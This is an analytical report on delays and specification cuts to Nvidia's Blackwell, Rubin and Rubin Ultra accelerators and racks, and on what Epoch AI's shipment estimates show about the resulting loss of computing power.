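A mask is a glass plate that carries the pattern for one layer of a chip. A factory shines light through it to print the pattern on the wafer, and an advanced processor needs dozens of masks. Taiwan's Commercial Times reported that Nvidia had changed six layers, all in the metal wiring that the factory adds after the transistors. TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Blackwell Overcomes Delays, as GB200 Reportedly Sets for December Mass Production* relayed the report and added that Nvidia therefore didn't need a full new tape-out. A factory can sometimes hold half-finished wafers before the metal stage and complete them with the new masks, which saves weeks.

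The details are somewhat uncertain. According to the same report, Nvidia was expected to package the GB200 with the older CoWoS-S for the rest of 2024, but the two-die design seems too large for that. A forum post, *Why the Blackwell delay?*, which appears to quote The Information's original article, mentions a new production test run at TSMC before mass production could start, which would be a sensible precaution even for a partial change.

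Analysts disagreed about how long the change had delayed Nvidia. In Fierce Sensors' *Nvidia's Blackwell fix to bust out billions in Q4*, Jack Gold of J. Gold Associates called a mask change "not really that big of a deal", while Patrick Moorhead of Moor Insights & Strategy thought it had undoubtedly delayed Nvidia by months. They may have been describing different parts of the job. Making a few masks is fairly quick, but engineers must first find the fault and check the correction, and the factory must then process wafers with the new pattern, test them and send them for packaging.

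Huang told analysts on August 28 that the mask change was complete. Commercial Times expected the revised chip by late October, mass production of the GB200 in December, and large deliveries to server makers in the first quarter of 2025. On this schedule, the factories needed at least three more months after Nvidia fixed the design to supply working machines in large numbers.

### How a low yield cuts output

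Nobody outside the companies knows how low Blackwell's yield fell, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose TSMC can process 10,000 CoWoS-L wafers a month for Nvidia and each wafer holds 15 packages. Monthly output is then:

good packages = wafers × packages per wafer × package yield

At a package yield of 90 percent, TSMC delivers 135,000 working GPUs a month. At 60 percent it delivers 90,000, a third fewer. To get back to 135,000 without fixing the fault, it would need 15,000 wafers a month, which is 50 percent more capacity. At 60 percent, TSMC also scraps 60,000 packages a month instead of 15,000, and with them 120,000 dies and 480,000 memory stacks.

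If the problem lasts three months, Nvidia ends up 135,000 GPUs short, which is one month of normal output. Fixing the yield returns production to 135,000 a month, but the running total stays a month behind the original plan until TSMC adds capacity. This can happen without changing the launch date, in which case the delay is purely a volume slip.

The result depends on when the fault shows up. If tests had caught it in the dies before packaging, Nvidia could have thrown the bad ones away and, given some notice, ordered more processor wafers, which weren't scarce. Packaging output would have stayed at 135,000. A fault that shows up only after packaging reduces output much more because it wastes packaging capacity, the scarcest part of the process.

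In the real case, packaging capacity was also short. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia and TSMC had planned to reach more than a million chips a quarter, but that most of TSMC's existing lines were for CoWoS-S. TSMC was converting some of them to CoWoS-L and building a new CoWoS-L plant. Blackwell would probably have arrived more slowly than planned even if the chip had had no flaws. SemiAnalysis concluded that the problems reduced volumes more than they delayed the first shipments, and that the effects would last into the first half of 2025.

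SemiAnalysis also expected Nvidia to give nearly all its limited supply to the racks and to cancel most of its eight-GPU Blackwell servers. It expected a simpler chip with one die, the B200A, to fill the gap, since TSMC could package it with CoWoS-S. However, Nvidia didn't abandon the eight-GPU servers. The B200 that TechInsights took apart in early 2025 came from one.

Nvidia's accounts give a rough idea of the cost. Its gross margin fell from 78.4 to 75.1 percent in the quarter that ended in July 2024, which Nvidia attributed mainly to write-downs on "low-yielding Blackwell material" and a higher share of new products. On sales of $30 billion, that drop was worth about $1 billion. The write-downs were an unknown part of it, and they don't include the value of the chips Nvidia couldn't make.

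### The racks

Working chips still had to be assembled into racks. A GB200 NVL72 rack draws about 125 kilowatts, compared with 12 to 20 for a standard data center rack, so it needs liquid cooling. Hoses carry water through the rack, and couplings let technicians disconnect a tray of processors for repair. In August 2024 Patel and colleagues listed problems with overheating, power delivery, circuit boards and leaking couplings, but called most of them minor and blamed the chip package for the fall in volumes.

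*Nvidia's Blackwell Back on Track. Servers Ship in December*, from the newsletter Culpium, reported that the NVL72's delivery date had slipped from early November to January, then moved up to the first week of December. In mid-November, The Information reported that Nvidia had asked suppliers to change the rack design several times because of overheating. Huang didn't address the report directly, according to Fortune (2024), but told analysts that production was "in full steam".

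In January 2025, The Information reported that some of the first racks were overheating and had faults in the connections between chips, and that several large customers had reduced or postponed orders. Connections matter more in a rack than in an ordinary server because all 72 GPUs have to work as one machine. If each GPU and its links had a 99 percent chance of working when first switched on, independently of the others, every GPU would work in 92 percent of eight-GPU servers but in only 48 percent of 72-GPU racks. To allow for failures, Nvidia recommended keeping at least one tray in each rack in reserve, according to SemiAnalysis. One tray in an NVL72 holds four GPUs, or about 6 percent of the computing power a customer has paid for.

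SemiAnalysis was probably right in August that the rack problems were minor, because there were too few chips to fill the racks, but the problems mattered more once the chips arrived.

The best evidence for when the racks shipped in volume comes from Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held on May 28. Kress said that manufacturing yields had improved significantly and that the racks were now generally available. She also said that the largest cloud companies were, on average, each deploying nearly 1,000 NVL72 racks, or 72,000 GPUs, per week. That last figure is hard to take literally, because on the same call she gave Microsoft as an example of a company that had "already deployed tens of thousands of Blackwell GPUs", which would have taken little more than a week at that rate. Kress may have been describing a very recent peak, or a total for all the cloud companies together.

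Even so, the call supports a date in the spring of 2025. In May 2024 Nvidia expected customers to have Blackwell data centers running by the end of January 2025. Some did, with early racks or eight-GPU servers, but those that had planned around large numbers of racks probably waited another three or four months. Many of them bought more Hopper chips in the meantime.

### Revenue against guidance

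Nvidia's revenue is the closest thing to a public record of how quickly Blackwell production grew. Nvidia described Blackwell as short of supply throughout this period, so its sales were limited by how much it could make. Revenue is therefore a better guide to production here than it would be in a weak market.

| Quarter ended | Guidance | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| July 28, 2024 | Blackwell shipments to start (May 2024) | samples only |
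| October 27, 2024 | Blackwell ramp (May 2024) | 13,000 sample GPUs |
| January 26, 2025 | "several billion dollars" of Blackwell (August 2024), then more than that (November 2024) | $11.0 billion of Blackwell |
| April 27, 2025 | $43.0 billion in total, no figure for Blackwell | $44.1 billion in total, with just under $24 billion from Blackwell |
| July 27, 2025 | $45.0 billion in total, no figure for Blackwell | $46.7 billion in total, with Blackwell data center revenue up 17 percent |

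The quarter that ended in January 2025 is the only one with both a dollar forecast for Blackwell and a result. Nvidia first forecast several billion dollars in revenue, then told analysts in November that it was on track to exceed this, as Fierce Sensors reported. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025) reports $11.0 billion and calls it the fastest product ramp in the company's history. Blackwell already made up about a third of the revenue from data center processors.

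For the next quarter, Nvidia reported $34.2 billion of revenue from data center processors, and Kress put Blackwell's share at nearly 70 percent, which implies roughly $24 billion. Quiver Quantitative's summary of Nvidia's results reports growth of 17 percent in the quarter after that, but this figure may include networking equipment, so it can't safely be applied to the $24 billion. By November 2025, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Smashes Earnings On Surging Blackwell Sales Amid AI Boom*, Kress was describing the improved version, Blackwell Ultra, as Nvidia's leading architecture for every type of customer.

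The $11.0 billion in the table beat a target that Nvidia set after the delay, so it does not show that Blackwell did better than originally planned. Nvidia gave its first dollar forecast for Blackwell in August 2024, when it had already fixed the mask and moved the ramp. It had published no Blackwell forecast for the two quarters in which Huang had originally promised shipments and a ramp, so there is no baseline for measuring the missing sales in dollars. Moorhead pointed out in August that without specific forecasts nobody outside Nvidia could know the effect of the delay.

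The delay may also partly explain how fast the ramp was. While engineers corrected the GPU, suppliers could keep making other parts, and customers had another quarter to prepare. A late product can therefore sell better in its first quarter than it would have if it had launched on time.

### What Blackwell says about the next chip

With Blackwell, Nvidia introduced a two-die GPU, a packaging method that TSMC had never used in high volume, and a liquid-cooled rack of 72 GPUs, all at once. Huang told reporters that Nvidia had designed seven types of chip from scratch and had to bring them all into production together. Blackwell Ultra kept the rack's design and its physical, electrical and mechanical specifications, and it shipped on time in July 2025, about two months after the first samples. That suggests Blackwell's problems came mostly from the new technology. The comparison is weaker evidence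 than it seems, though, because Blackwell Ultra was a refresh, and the other two refreshes in the record were also on time.

Dividing the delay among its causes is harder. The mask flaw, the shortage of CoWoS-L capacity and the problems with the racks overlapped, and fixing one sooner might only have exposed the next. If Nvidia had got the mask right the first time, it would have shipped some chips in the summer of 2024, but perhaps not many, and the racks might still have been late.

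The detailed coverage of Blackwell can mislead readers about how often such problems occur. Journalists and analysts studied Blackwell closely because it was late and Nvidia's customers were waiting to spend billions of dollars on it. A company that finds a similar flaw six months earlier fixes it quietly, and outsiders never hear of it. Discovering a serious design flaw just before mass production is "highly unusual", according to the passage that seems to come from The Information's article.

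The 30 percent of promised dates that chip makers missed already includes Blackwell, so a forecaster who raises that figure because of Blackwell counts the same delay twice. The details of the delay are more useful for judging which future chips are most at risk of delay, such as those that depend on a new package, memory or rack.

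## Rubin and Rubin Ultra: late memory, lower specifications and a postponed rack

Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, needed a new kind of memory, HBM4. Nvidia shipped the chip in the half-year it had promised, but its memory and the links between GPUs were slower than Nvidia was still advertising in August 2026. Nvidia's plans for Rubin Ultra, due in 2027, have reportedly changed much more. The processor now has half as many dies, the memory stacks are shorter, and the rack designed for it won't ship until 2028.

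### An on-time launch

Nvidia set out its plan for Rubin in March 2025. Wccftech described a GPU with two dies, each about as large as is practical to make, 288 gigabytes of HBM4 and up to 50 petaflops in 4-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format suited to running models. A rack would reach 3,600 petaflops and launch in the second half of 2026. Nvidia named the rack NVL144 for its 144 dies, but later went back to counting GPUs and renamed it NVL72.

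A prominent report of a delay followed in August 2025. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Denies Rubin Delay as AMD MI450 Spurs Redesign Speculation* (2025) summarizes Fubon Research's claim that Nvidia was redesigning Rubin to compete with AMD's upcoming MI450. Rubin had first taped out in June, and Fubon expected a second tape-out in late September or October, which would limit how many chips Nvidia could ship in 2026. TrendForce also cites an estimate that the delay could last four to six months. Nvidia told two financial news outlets that the reports were false and that Rubin was on schedule. The second tape-out may have been planned all along.

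Nvidia had the first Rubin samples in its labs by late 2025. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Shows Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip For The First Time* reported that Huang expected mass production in the third or fourth quarter of 2026. Days later, TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Rubin GPUs enter production* relayed a Taiwanese report that production had begun. When Huang announced "full production" in January 2026, Nvidia's engineers were still getting the first systems to work, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Launches Next-Generation Rubin AI Compute Platform at CES 2026*.

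Forecasts of Rubin's volume fell during 2026, but its launch date held. TrendForce cut its forecast for Rubin's share of Nvidia's high-end shipments that year from 29 to 22 percent, which means about a quarter fewer Rubin GPUs if total high-end shipments stay the same. Nvidia's May 31 announcement of full production still put production shipments in the fall.

Accounts differ on when shipments began. *Nvidia Rubin Architecture* (Peterson, 2026), an article on a cloud company's website, says that volume shipments started in August and that Rubin was still scarce in November. TecStudio's *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (2026), published on October 29, says Nvidia had been shipping racks to customers since the previous week. Both could be right, because Nvidia sells much of its hardware to server makers, who then build the racks.

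The revenue also suggests that shipments started earlier. *NVIDIA Trims Vera Rubin Memory* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the research firm Bernstein estimated the price of a rack at $9.1 million. At that price, the $20 billion of Rubin sales that Shilov reported for the quarter to October 25 would pay for about 2,200 racks, or nearly 160,000 GPUs. Nvidia could hardly have shipped that many in the last week of the quarter. Either start date falls within the promised second half of 2026.

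### Getting HBM4 to run fast enough

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that moves between a GPU and its memory each second. Each HBM4 stack has 2,048 data pins, and Rubin has eight stacks. The bandwidth is:

bandwidth = stacks × pins per stack × bits per second per pin ÷ 8

Dividing by eight converts bits to bytes. At 10 gigabits per second per pin, eight stacks supply about 20.5 terabytes per second (TB/s).

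Nvidia has to qualify a memory maker's stacks before it can use them. The maker sends samples, and Nvidia tests whether they run reliably at the required speed beside a hot processor. The maker must then produce stacks of the same quality in large numbers. Some stacks run faster than others, so if Nvidia asks for a higher speed, fewer pass.

TweakTown reported that Nvidia had HBM4 samples from all the major memory makers by late 2025. In January 2026 Nvidia set Rubin's memory bandwidth target at 22 TB/s, which requires 10.7 gigabits per second from every pin. The suppliers struggled to reach it. Soon after the first samples went to customers, Windows Report's *NVIDIA Reportedly Reduces Rubin HBM4 Bandwidth Target Amid Supply Constraints*, drawing on TechPowerUp and SemiAnalysis, reported that early shipments would run at closer to 20 TB/s. SemiAnalysis expected SK hynix to supply about 70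 percent of Rubin's HBM4 and Samsung the rest, with none from Micron. If so, trouble at either supplier would affect a large part of Rubin's production.

AMD's design depends less on fast memory. TrendForce listed the MI400 series with twelve HBM4 stacks and 19.6 TB/s of bandwidth, which requires only 6.4 gigabits per second per pin. Nvidia uses eight stacks, so it needs 9.6 gigabits per second per pin to match that bandwidth. Competition with AMD may be why Nvidia kept raising its target, although Nvidia hasn't said so.

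Lowering the memory speed requirement can prevent a larger shortfall in GPU production and so increase the total supply of computing power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that memory makers deliver a million stacks a month, of which 60 percent can run at the speed needed for 22 TB/s per GPU and 90 percent at the speed needed for 19.2 TB/s. Nvidia can build 75,000 GPUs a month at the higher speed and 112,500 at the lower speed. Each of the slower GPUs has 13 percent less memory bandwidth, but a month's output has 31 percent more bandwidth in total and 50 percent more processing power.

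### The October changes

The specifications on Nvidia's product page still listed 22 TB/s when the cloud company Spheron copied them on August 16, 2026. The current figures come from the same page. Nvidia's NVLink connects the GPUs inside a rack, while the network connects racks to one another.

| Specification | August 2026 | Current | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory per GPU | 288 GB | 288 GB | none |
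| Memory bandwidth per GPU | 22 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | −13% |
| NVLink bandwidth per GPU | 3.6 TB/s | 3.0 TB/s | −17% |
| NVLink bandwidth per rack | 260 TB/s | 216 TB/s | −17% |
| Network bandwidth per rack | 28.8 TB/s | 32.4 TB/s | +12.5% |
| 4-bit training speed per GPU | 35 petaflops | 35 petaflops | none |
| 8-bit training speed per GPU | 17.5 petaflops | 17.5 petaflops | none |

Nvidia made the changes in the second half of October without announcing them. Amir (2026), in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, called it a quiet edit. According to TecStudio, a spokesperson told Wccftech that the old figures had been preliminary targets and that the new ones were what the system sustains in volume production. That is a fair description of how chip makers work, but Nvidia had published the old figures on a product page and had been announcing full production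 since January.

The specifications of the eight-GPU server, the HGX Rubin NVL8, fell more than the rack's. PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* reports that its memory fell from 2.3 to 2 terabytes and its memory bandwidth from 176 to 130 TB/s, or 26 percent. Two terabytes is close to what the server would have if each GPU used seven memory stacks instead of eight, but this is only a guess from the arithmetic. TecStudio also lists a drop in 4-bit training speed from 280 to 270 petaflops, which seems to apply only to the eight-GPU server, since 280 is eight times 35.

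The memory makers' difficulties probably explain some of the loss of memory bandwidth, but they can't explain the slower NVLink, which doesn't run through the memory. Nvidia hasn't given a reason for that cut.

### Which promise to measure against

Nvidia reportedly gave at least three targets for Rubin's memory bandwidth before it settled on 19.2 TB/s.

| Target set in | Bandwidth per GPU | Speed per pin | Final figure against target |
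|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 13 TB/s | 6.3 Gb/s | 48% higher |
| September 2025 | 20.5 TB/s | 10.0 Gb/s | 6% lower |
| January 2026 | 22 TB/s | 10.7 Gb/s | 13% lower |

Someone who built a forecast on the March 2025 roadmap therefore got much more bandwidth than expected, while a cloud company that planned its purchases in the spring of 2026 got less. Both comparisons are valid, but a record of many chips needs one rule. The earlier count of launch dates used the first sufficiently specific promise, and by that rule Rubin's memory bandwidth didn't slip. Measuring from the highest target instead would mark a chip as falling short whenever it missed a raised target, even if it beat the original plan.

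NVLink is a clearer case of a specification slip, although it got less attention. According to Wccftech, the original plan was for Rubin to double Blackwell's NVLink speed of 1.8 TB/s per GPU, which implies 3.6 TB/s. Nvidia kept to that figure until October 2026, but the final speed is 3.0 TB/s, 17 percent lower.

None of this changes the compute in a typical forecast, because forecasters usually count peak operations per second. The rack's 8-bit training speed, 1,260 petaflops, is slightly above the 1,200 that Nvidia promised in March 2025. The slower memory and links affect utilization, by an amount that depends on the workload.

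Slower memory affects running a model most, because a GPU has to read its share of the model from memory to produce each new piece of text. If that share is 100 gigabytes, the GPU can read it 220 times a second at 22 TB/s but only 192 times at 19.2 TB/s. A company whose work depends entirely on memory speed would need about 15 percent more GPUs than it had planned. Training usually involves many more calculations on each number read from memory, so it should slow down less. The slower NVLink could matter more for training mixture-of-experts models, which divide their work among specialized sub-networks on different GPUs and so move a lot of data between them.

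Nvidia also told Wccftech that the independent benchmarks published so far used the production specifications, so those results don't need correcting. Some claims on Nvidia's product page are still projections, including the claim that Rubin can train a large mixture-of-experts model with a quarter of the GPUs Blackwell needs.

### Rubin Ultra loses two dies

The original Rubin Ultra, announced for 2027, was a much larger chip than Rubin. Wccftech's 2025 article describes four dies in one package, a terabyte of memory and 100 petaflops in 4-bit arithmetic, twice Rubin's figure. Each rack would hold 144 packages.

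By the end of June 2026, Nvidia had reportedly replaced the four-die version with a two-die one. Schilling's *Probleme beim Packaging* attributes the change to packaging problems. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) cites manufacturing concerns and says the change halves each package's computing power. Packaging is a plausible cause because a four-die package is about twice the size of a two-die one, and the bending that SemiAnalysis described in Blackwell gets worse as packages grow.

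Halving the number of dies in each Rubin Ultra package doesn't necessarily halve the total computing power, because TSMC can still make as many dies and put them into twice as many packages. Forecasts based on dies or wafers may need little change, but multiplying the old number of packages by 100 petaflops will give a total twice as high as it should be. Customers will need more packages for the same work, and probably more racks, cables and floor space. At 50 petaflops, a Rubin Ultra package would also be no faster than Rubin, so unless Nvidia makes each die faster, most of the improvement over Rubin will have to come from elsewhere.

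It may not come from memory capacity. In August, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* reported that Nvidia was trying versions with as little as 192 gigabytes of memory, and some with HBM4 instead of a newer generation. In September, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) reported that Nvidia was shifting from stacks of twelve memory chips to stacks of eight.

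These reports are consistent with each other. Rubin's 288 gigabytes of memory come from eight 36-gigabyte stacks. Stacks two thirds as tall, made with the same memory chips, would hold 24 gigabytes each, or 192 in total. A shorter stack has the same number of data pins, so it doesn't have to be slower. But less of a model fits on each GPU, so developers have to spread large models over more GPUs.

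Cost is the likely reason. Zafar reports that Bernstein warned HBM4 could reach $53 per gigabyte by 2027. At that price, a terabyte would cost about $53,000, and 192 gigabytes about $10,000. But Nvidia doesn't have to sell every configuration it tests, and the final Rubin Ultra could have more memory than the smallest test version.

### A circuit board with 78 layers

Rubin Ultra's rack has a new design, which Nvidia calls Kyber. Huang showed parts of it on stage in March 2026. Kyber would connect 144 GPUs through NVLink, twice as many as the current rack, Oberon. In Oberon, copper cables carry the signals between GPUs. Doing the same in Kyber would take more than 20,000 cables, so Nvidia replaced them with a midplane, one large circuit board between the GPUs and the switches that connect them.

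SemiAnalysis reported on July 5 that Nvidia had postponed Kyber by more than a year, to 2028, because this board was too hard to manufacture. Trade analyses cited by Tom's Hardware describe three 26-layer boards pressed together into one 78-layer board of almost a square meter. The gaps between its copper lines are 25 micrometers or less, and the lines' electrical properties can vary by no more than 5 percent before the signals become unreadable.

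A technician can replace a bad cable, but not a broken copper line inside a finished board. Suppose a board needs 20,000 good connections and each independently has a 99.99 percent chance of working. Only 14 percent of the boards would be perfect. At 99.999 percent, 82 percent would be. The figures for Kyber aren't public, but the example shows why a board can work in a demonstration years before a factory can make thousands of them.

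Nvidia had a substitute, the NVL72x2, which joined two Oberon racks back to back. According to SemiAnalysis, Nvidia canceled it after its largest customers objected to running two cabinets as one machine. SemiAnalysis also expects delays or small volumes for a third option, the NVL576, which connects eight Oberon racks with optical links. (In 2025, Nvidia had used the name NVL576 for the single rack with 144 four-die packages, so old and new articles can refer to different machines.)

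If all of this is right, Nvidia can launch Rubin Ultra in 2027 as promised, but customers will get a much smaller machine. The original rack would have had 144 packages with 100 petaflops each, or 14,400 petaflops. If each two-die package runs at half the original speed, an Oberon rack with 72 of them would have about 3,600 petaflops, a quarter as much. Customers can buy four racks to match the original's computing power, but data moves much more slowly between racks than within one, which makes very large models harder to run efficiently.

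Tom's Hardware points out that Nvidia's rivals plan to connect more chips in 2027 and 2028. AMD's next system has up to 256 accelerators, and Google's TPU 8t connects up to 9,600. The numbers aren't directly comparable, since the chips differ in speed and the companies connect them in different ways.

In response, an Nvidia representative told Tom's Hardware on July 6 that "our roadmap is intact", but the company didn't answer follow-up questions about which version of the roadmap that meant. *NVIDIA Quashes Rubin & Kyber Rack Delay Rumors* (Mujtaba, 2026) gives the phrase as "chip roadmap", which need not include a rack. Supply-chain sources in Taiwan similarly told Tu (2026), in *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*, that a delay to the Kyber rack was unlikely to change Nvidia's plans for its chips.

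Nvidia's newest statement doesn't settle the question, because Kress's "on track" remark in the results published on November 17 named neither Rubin Ultra nor Kyber. Nvidia could easily confirm a 2027 date for the rack, but it hasn't done so in any of these replies. That makes SemiAnalysis's report more believable, though companies have many other reasons not to discuss future products.

### Delay reports and denials against the outcomes

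Six reports of problems with Blackwell, Rubin and Kyber got wide attention. Nvidia publicly responded to most of them, and the outcome is now known for five.

| Report | What it said | Nvidia's position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell chip, Aug 2024 | three months late or more | "on track to ramp" later that year | about three months late |
| Blackwell racks, Nov 2024 to Jan 2025 | overheating, redesigns, postponed orders | production "in full steam" | large volumes only in spring 2025 |
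| Rubin, Aug 2025 | four to six months late, few chips in 2026 | false, on schedule | on time, but scarce in November |
| Rubin memory, early 2026 | about 20 TB/s instead of 22 | still listed 22 in August | 19.2 TB/s |
| Rubin, July 2026 | manufacturing delays | "not true" | on time |
| Kyber, July 2026 | 2028 instead of 2027 | roadmap "intact" | not yet known |

The reports were right about both Blackwell delays and wrong about both Rubin delays, at least by Nvidia's public dates. The report on Rubin's memory was right and, if anything, slightly optimistic. Five cases are far too few to estimate how often such reports are right, and they leave out reports that were forgotten because nothing came of them.

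The kind of evidence behind each report may not explain the difference. The Information's sources for the Blackwell story had worked on the chip and its servers, and they described a fault that had already occurred, while Fubon inferred a delay from an extra tape-out. The Kyber report looks strong by that standard because it names the part that is hard to make. But SemiAnalysis also cited manufacturing problems when it forecast AMD's MI455X, and it was several months too pessimistic about the chip's first use. Wide coverage of the Kyber story doesn't strengthen it, because Tom's Hardware, Wccftech and others were responding to the same SemiAnalysis thread.

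None of Nvidia's denials in the table was plainly false. *Jensen refutes Vera Rubin's delay* (Hsiao, 2026) treats Huang's July answer as part of a running rebuttal of rumors, and that rebuttal has held up on Rubin's date. The wording of Nvidia's replies is more informative than the fact that it issued denials. In August 2025 Nvidia said that Rubin remained on its annual schedule, which still meant 2026, as first promised. A year earlier, when asked about Blackwell, Nvidia had replaced a promised quarter with "later in the year", and the chip missed its original date. Nvidia's reply about Kyber gave no date to check.

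Because the public promise for Rubin covered six months, Fubon may still have been right that Nvidia's internal schedule had slipped.

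## Shipment data: whether late chips meant less computing power

Developers can train models on several kinds of accelerator, so a late chip matters to a forecast mainly if it lowers the total computing power they receive. There is no sign that this total fell when Blackwell was late. Epoch AI estimates that chip makers delivered 26 percent more computing power in the third quarter of 2024, when Blackwell was supposed to be ramping up, than in the second, and 46 percent more in the fourth quarter than in the third. The delay could still have reduced deliveries by several hundred thousand H100-equivalents, because nobody can observe what Nvidia would have delivered on time.

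### Estimating sales from revenue

Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia sells by working backward from the company's accounts:

chips sold = revenue from data center processors × the chip's share of it ÷ average price

In the quarter that ended in January 2025, for example, Nvidia reported $11.0 billion in Blackwell revenue. Epoch AI estimates that a Blackwell GPU sold for $33,000 to $42,000 on average, which implies sales of roughly 260,000 to 330,000 GPUs. Epoch AI combines sales of different chips by comparing their peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic. By that measure, a Blackwell GPU equals about 2.5 H100s, so the quarter's sales came to around 750,000 H100-equivalents.

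Nvidia's shipment figures provide a partial check on the results. Huang said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which is close for Hopper and about 15 percent low for Blackwell.

The estimates for other companies are rougher. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, a chip designer that also handles the manufacturing orders. Epoch AI estimates Google's share of Broadcom's revenue, then divides it by a chip price estimated from manufacturing costs and Broadcom's profit margin. Its first estimate for Amazon's Trainium2, based largely on the size of Amazon's data centers, was about 2.5 million chips. It cut this to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed that figure. In January 2026, it raised its estimate of the computing power of all TPUs by 36 percent. According to Epoch AI's *AI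 Chip Sales*, most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

Errors of that size matter less for measuring growth, because an assumed chip price that is 10 percent too high in every quarter changes the totals but not their growth rate. Errors in timing matter more, because Blackwell's delay was about one quarter, which is close to the smallest shift the data can show. Nvidia's quarters end a month after calendar quarters, and Epoch AI converts them by assuming that sales were constant within each one. As a result, its table has Nvidia selling 215,000 B300s between April and June 2025, although the chip first shipped in July. The same method puts about two thirds of that first $11.0 billion of Blackwell revenue in 2024, although Nvidia probably shipped more of the chips in January than the method assumes.

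### Deliveries from 2023 to 2025

The table adds up the estimates for individual chips that Epoch AI generated in January 2026, except in the Trainium2 column, which uses the lower numbers implied by Epoch AI's newer data on spending per chip. The totals for the last quarter come from Voronoi's *Ranked*, a comparison of chip sellers. All amounts are in thousands of H100-equivalents, and the total includes chips that don't have their own column.

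| Quarter | Total | Growth | H100 and H200 | Blackwell | TPUs | Trainium2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 117 | – | 57 | – | 25 | – |
| Q2 2023 | 245 | 110% | 151 | – | 33 | – |
| Q3 2023 | 394 | 61% | 260 | – | 51 | – |
| Q4 2023 | 534 | 36% | 422 | – | 84 | – |
| Q1 2024 | 850 | 59% | 551 | – | 121 | 10 |
| Q2 2024 | 1,056 | 24% | 649 | – | 142 | 21 |
| Q3 2024 | 1,331 | 26% | 791 | – | 183 | 54 |
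| Q4 2024 | 1,947 | 46% | 681 | 508 | 283 | 128 |
| Q1 2025 | 2,573 | 32% | 329 | 1,316 | 440 | 142 |
| Q2 2025 | 2,930 | 14% | 228 | 1,646 | 627 | 170 |
| Q3 2025 | 3,700 | 26% | 127 | 2,244 | 796 | 196 |
| Q4 2025 | 4,515 | 22% | 23 | 2,937 | 976 | 221 |

The jump at the start of 2024 is partly artificial, because Epoch AI has no figures for AMD, Amazon and Huawei before then. The figures for Nvidia and Google alone grew by 30 percent that quarter.

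Quarterly deliveries never fell in 2024 or 2025, and a constant-growth trend fitted to those eight quarters rises by 28 percent a quarter, or about 2.7-fold a year. Deliveries in the third quarter of 2024 were 5 percent below that trend, a shortfall of nearly 80,000 H100-equivalents. But quarters differed from the trend by about 5 percent on average, and deliveries were already 4 percent below it in the second quarter, before Blackwell was late. They were 8 percent above the trend in the fourth quarter and 12 percent above it in the first quarter of 2025.

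The growth rate of deliveries did change, but in a way consistent with any new generation of chips. Deliveries grew by about 25 percent a quarter up to the third quarter of 2024, by 39 percent while Blackwell ramped up, and by 21 percent during the rest of 2025. With only two or three quarters in each period, these differences could easily come from errors in timing. A delay would mostly make the period of fast growth start later, and the data don't show when it would otherwise have started.

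### What customers bought instead

The third quarter of 2024 is the best place to look for substitution, because Blackwell was due to be arriving then but had been delayed. Deliveries rose by about 275,000 H100-equivalents that quarter. The H100 and H200 accounted for just over half of the increase, AMD for 18 percent, TPUs for 15 percent and Trainium2 for 12 percent.

Most of the extra Hopper chips must have been in production before Blackwell's delay became public in August. Epoch AI assumes that factories make an accelerator's dies about 16 weeks before it ships, so a GPU sold in September would have started as a wafer in the spring. Nvidia may have known about the fault some weeks before the press did, and it could have packaged spare dies or sold from stock. Even so, a large part of the extra Hopper supply was probably already on the way and would have arrived alongside Blackwell, rather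 than replacing it, if Blackwell had been on time.

Google and Amazon had even less room to respond to Nvidia's delay. Google's output more than doubled between the third quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, when it replaced an older TPU with Trillium, and Amazon was ramping up Trainium2 on its own schedule. Their growth supported the total during the delay but wasn't a reaction to it. AMD looks more like a substitute. Its deliveries rose to about 205,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2024 and had halved by the second quarter of 2025, once Blackwell was plentiful. However, new US export rules had also stopped AMD's sales to China by then.

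Customers who bought Hopper instead of Blackwell got about half as much computing power per dollar. Epoch AI rates the performance per dollar of Hopper chips at 0.90 in late 2024 and that of Blackwell's GB200 at 1.72, where 1 is an H100 at its 2025 price. A billion dollars therefore bought about 36,000 H100-equivalents of Hopper and would have bought about 68,000 of Blackwell. These prices cover only the accelerators, and older chips also need more servers, electricity and floor space for the same work.

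Across the market, performance per dollar barely improved from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell. Trillium and Trainium2 look far cheaper, with ratings of 5.7 and 4.3, but Epoch AI prices them at what Google and Amazon paid their suppliers. Outside developers had to rent them at rates that included the cloud company's margin.

Third-quarter sales also allow a rough estimate of how much computing power customers lost by buying older chips instead of Blackwell. Nvidia sold about 142,000 more H100s and H200s than in the second quarter, for around $4 billion. The same money spent on Blackwell would have bought 272,000 H100-equivalents, or 130,000 more, which is about a tenth of the quarter's deliveries. But this estimate assumes that Nvidia could have made the extra Blackwell GPUs, and money was not the main limit on its production.

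### When old and new chips need the same parts

Epoch AI also estimates how much of the world's chip-making capacity goes to accelerators. It starts from its own sales figures, then uses each chip's design and yield to work out the processor wafers, packaging and memory that went into it. It assigns two thirds of the packaging and memory to the quarter before the sale and adds the chips that Nvidia and AMD hold in stock.

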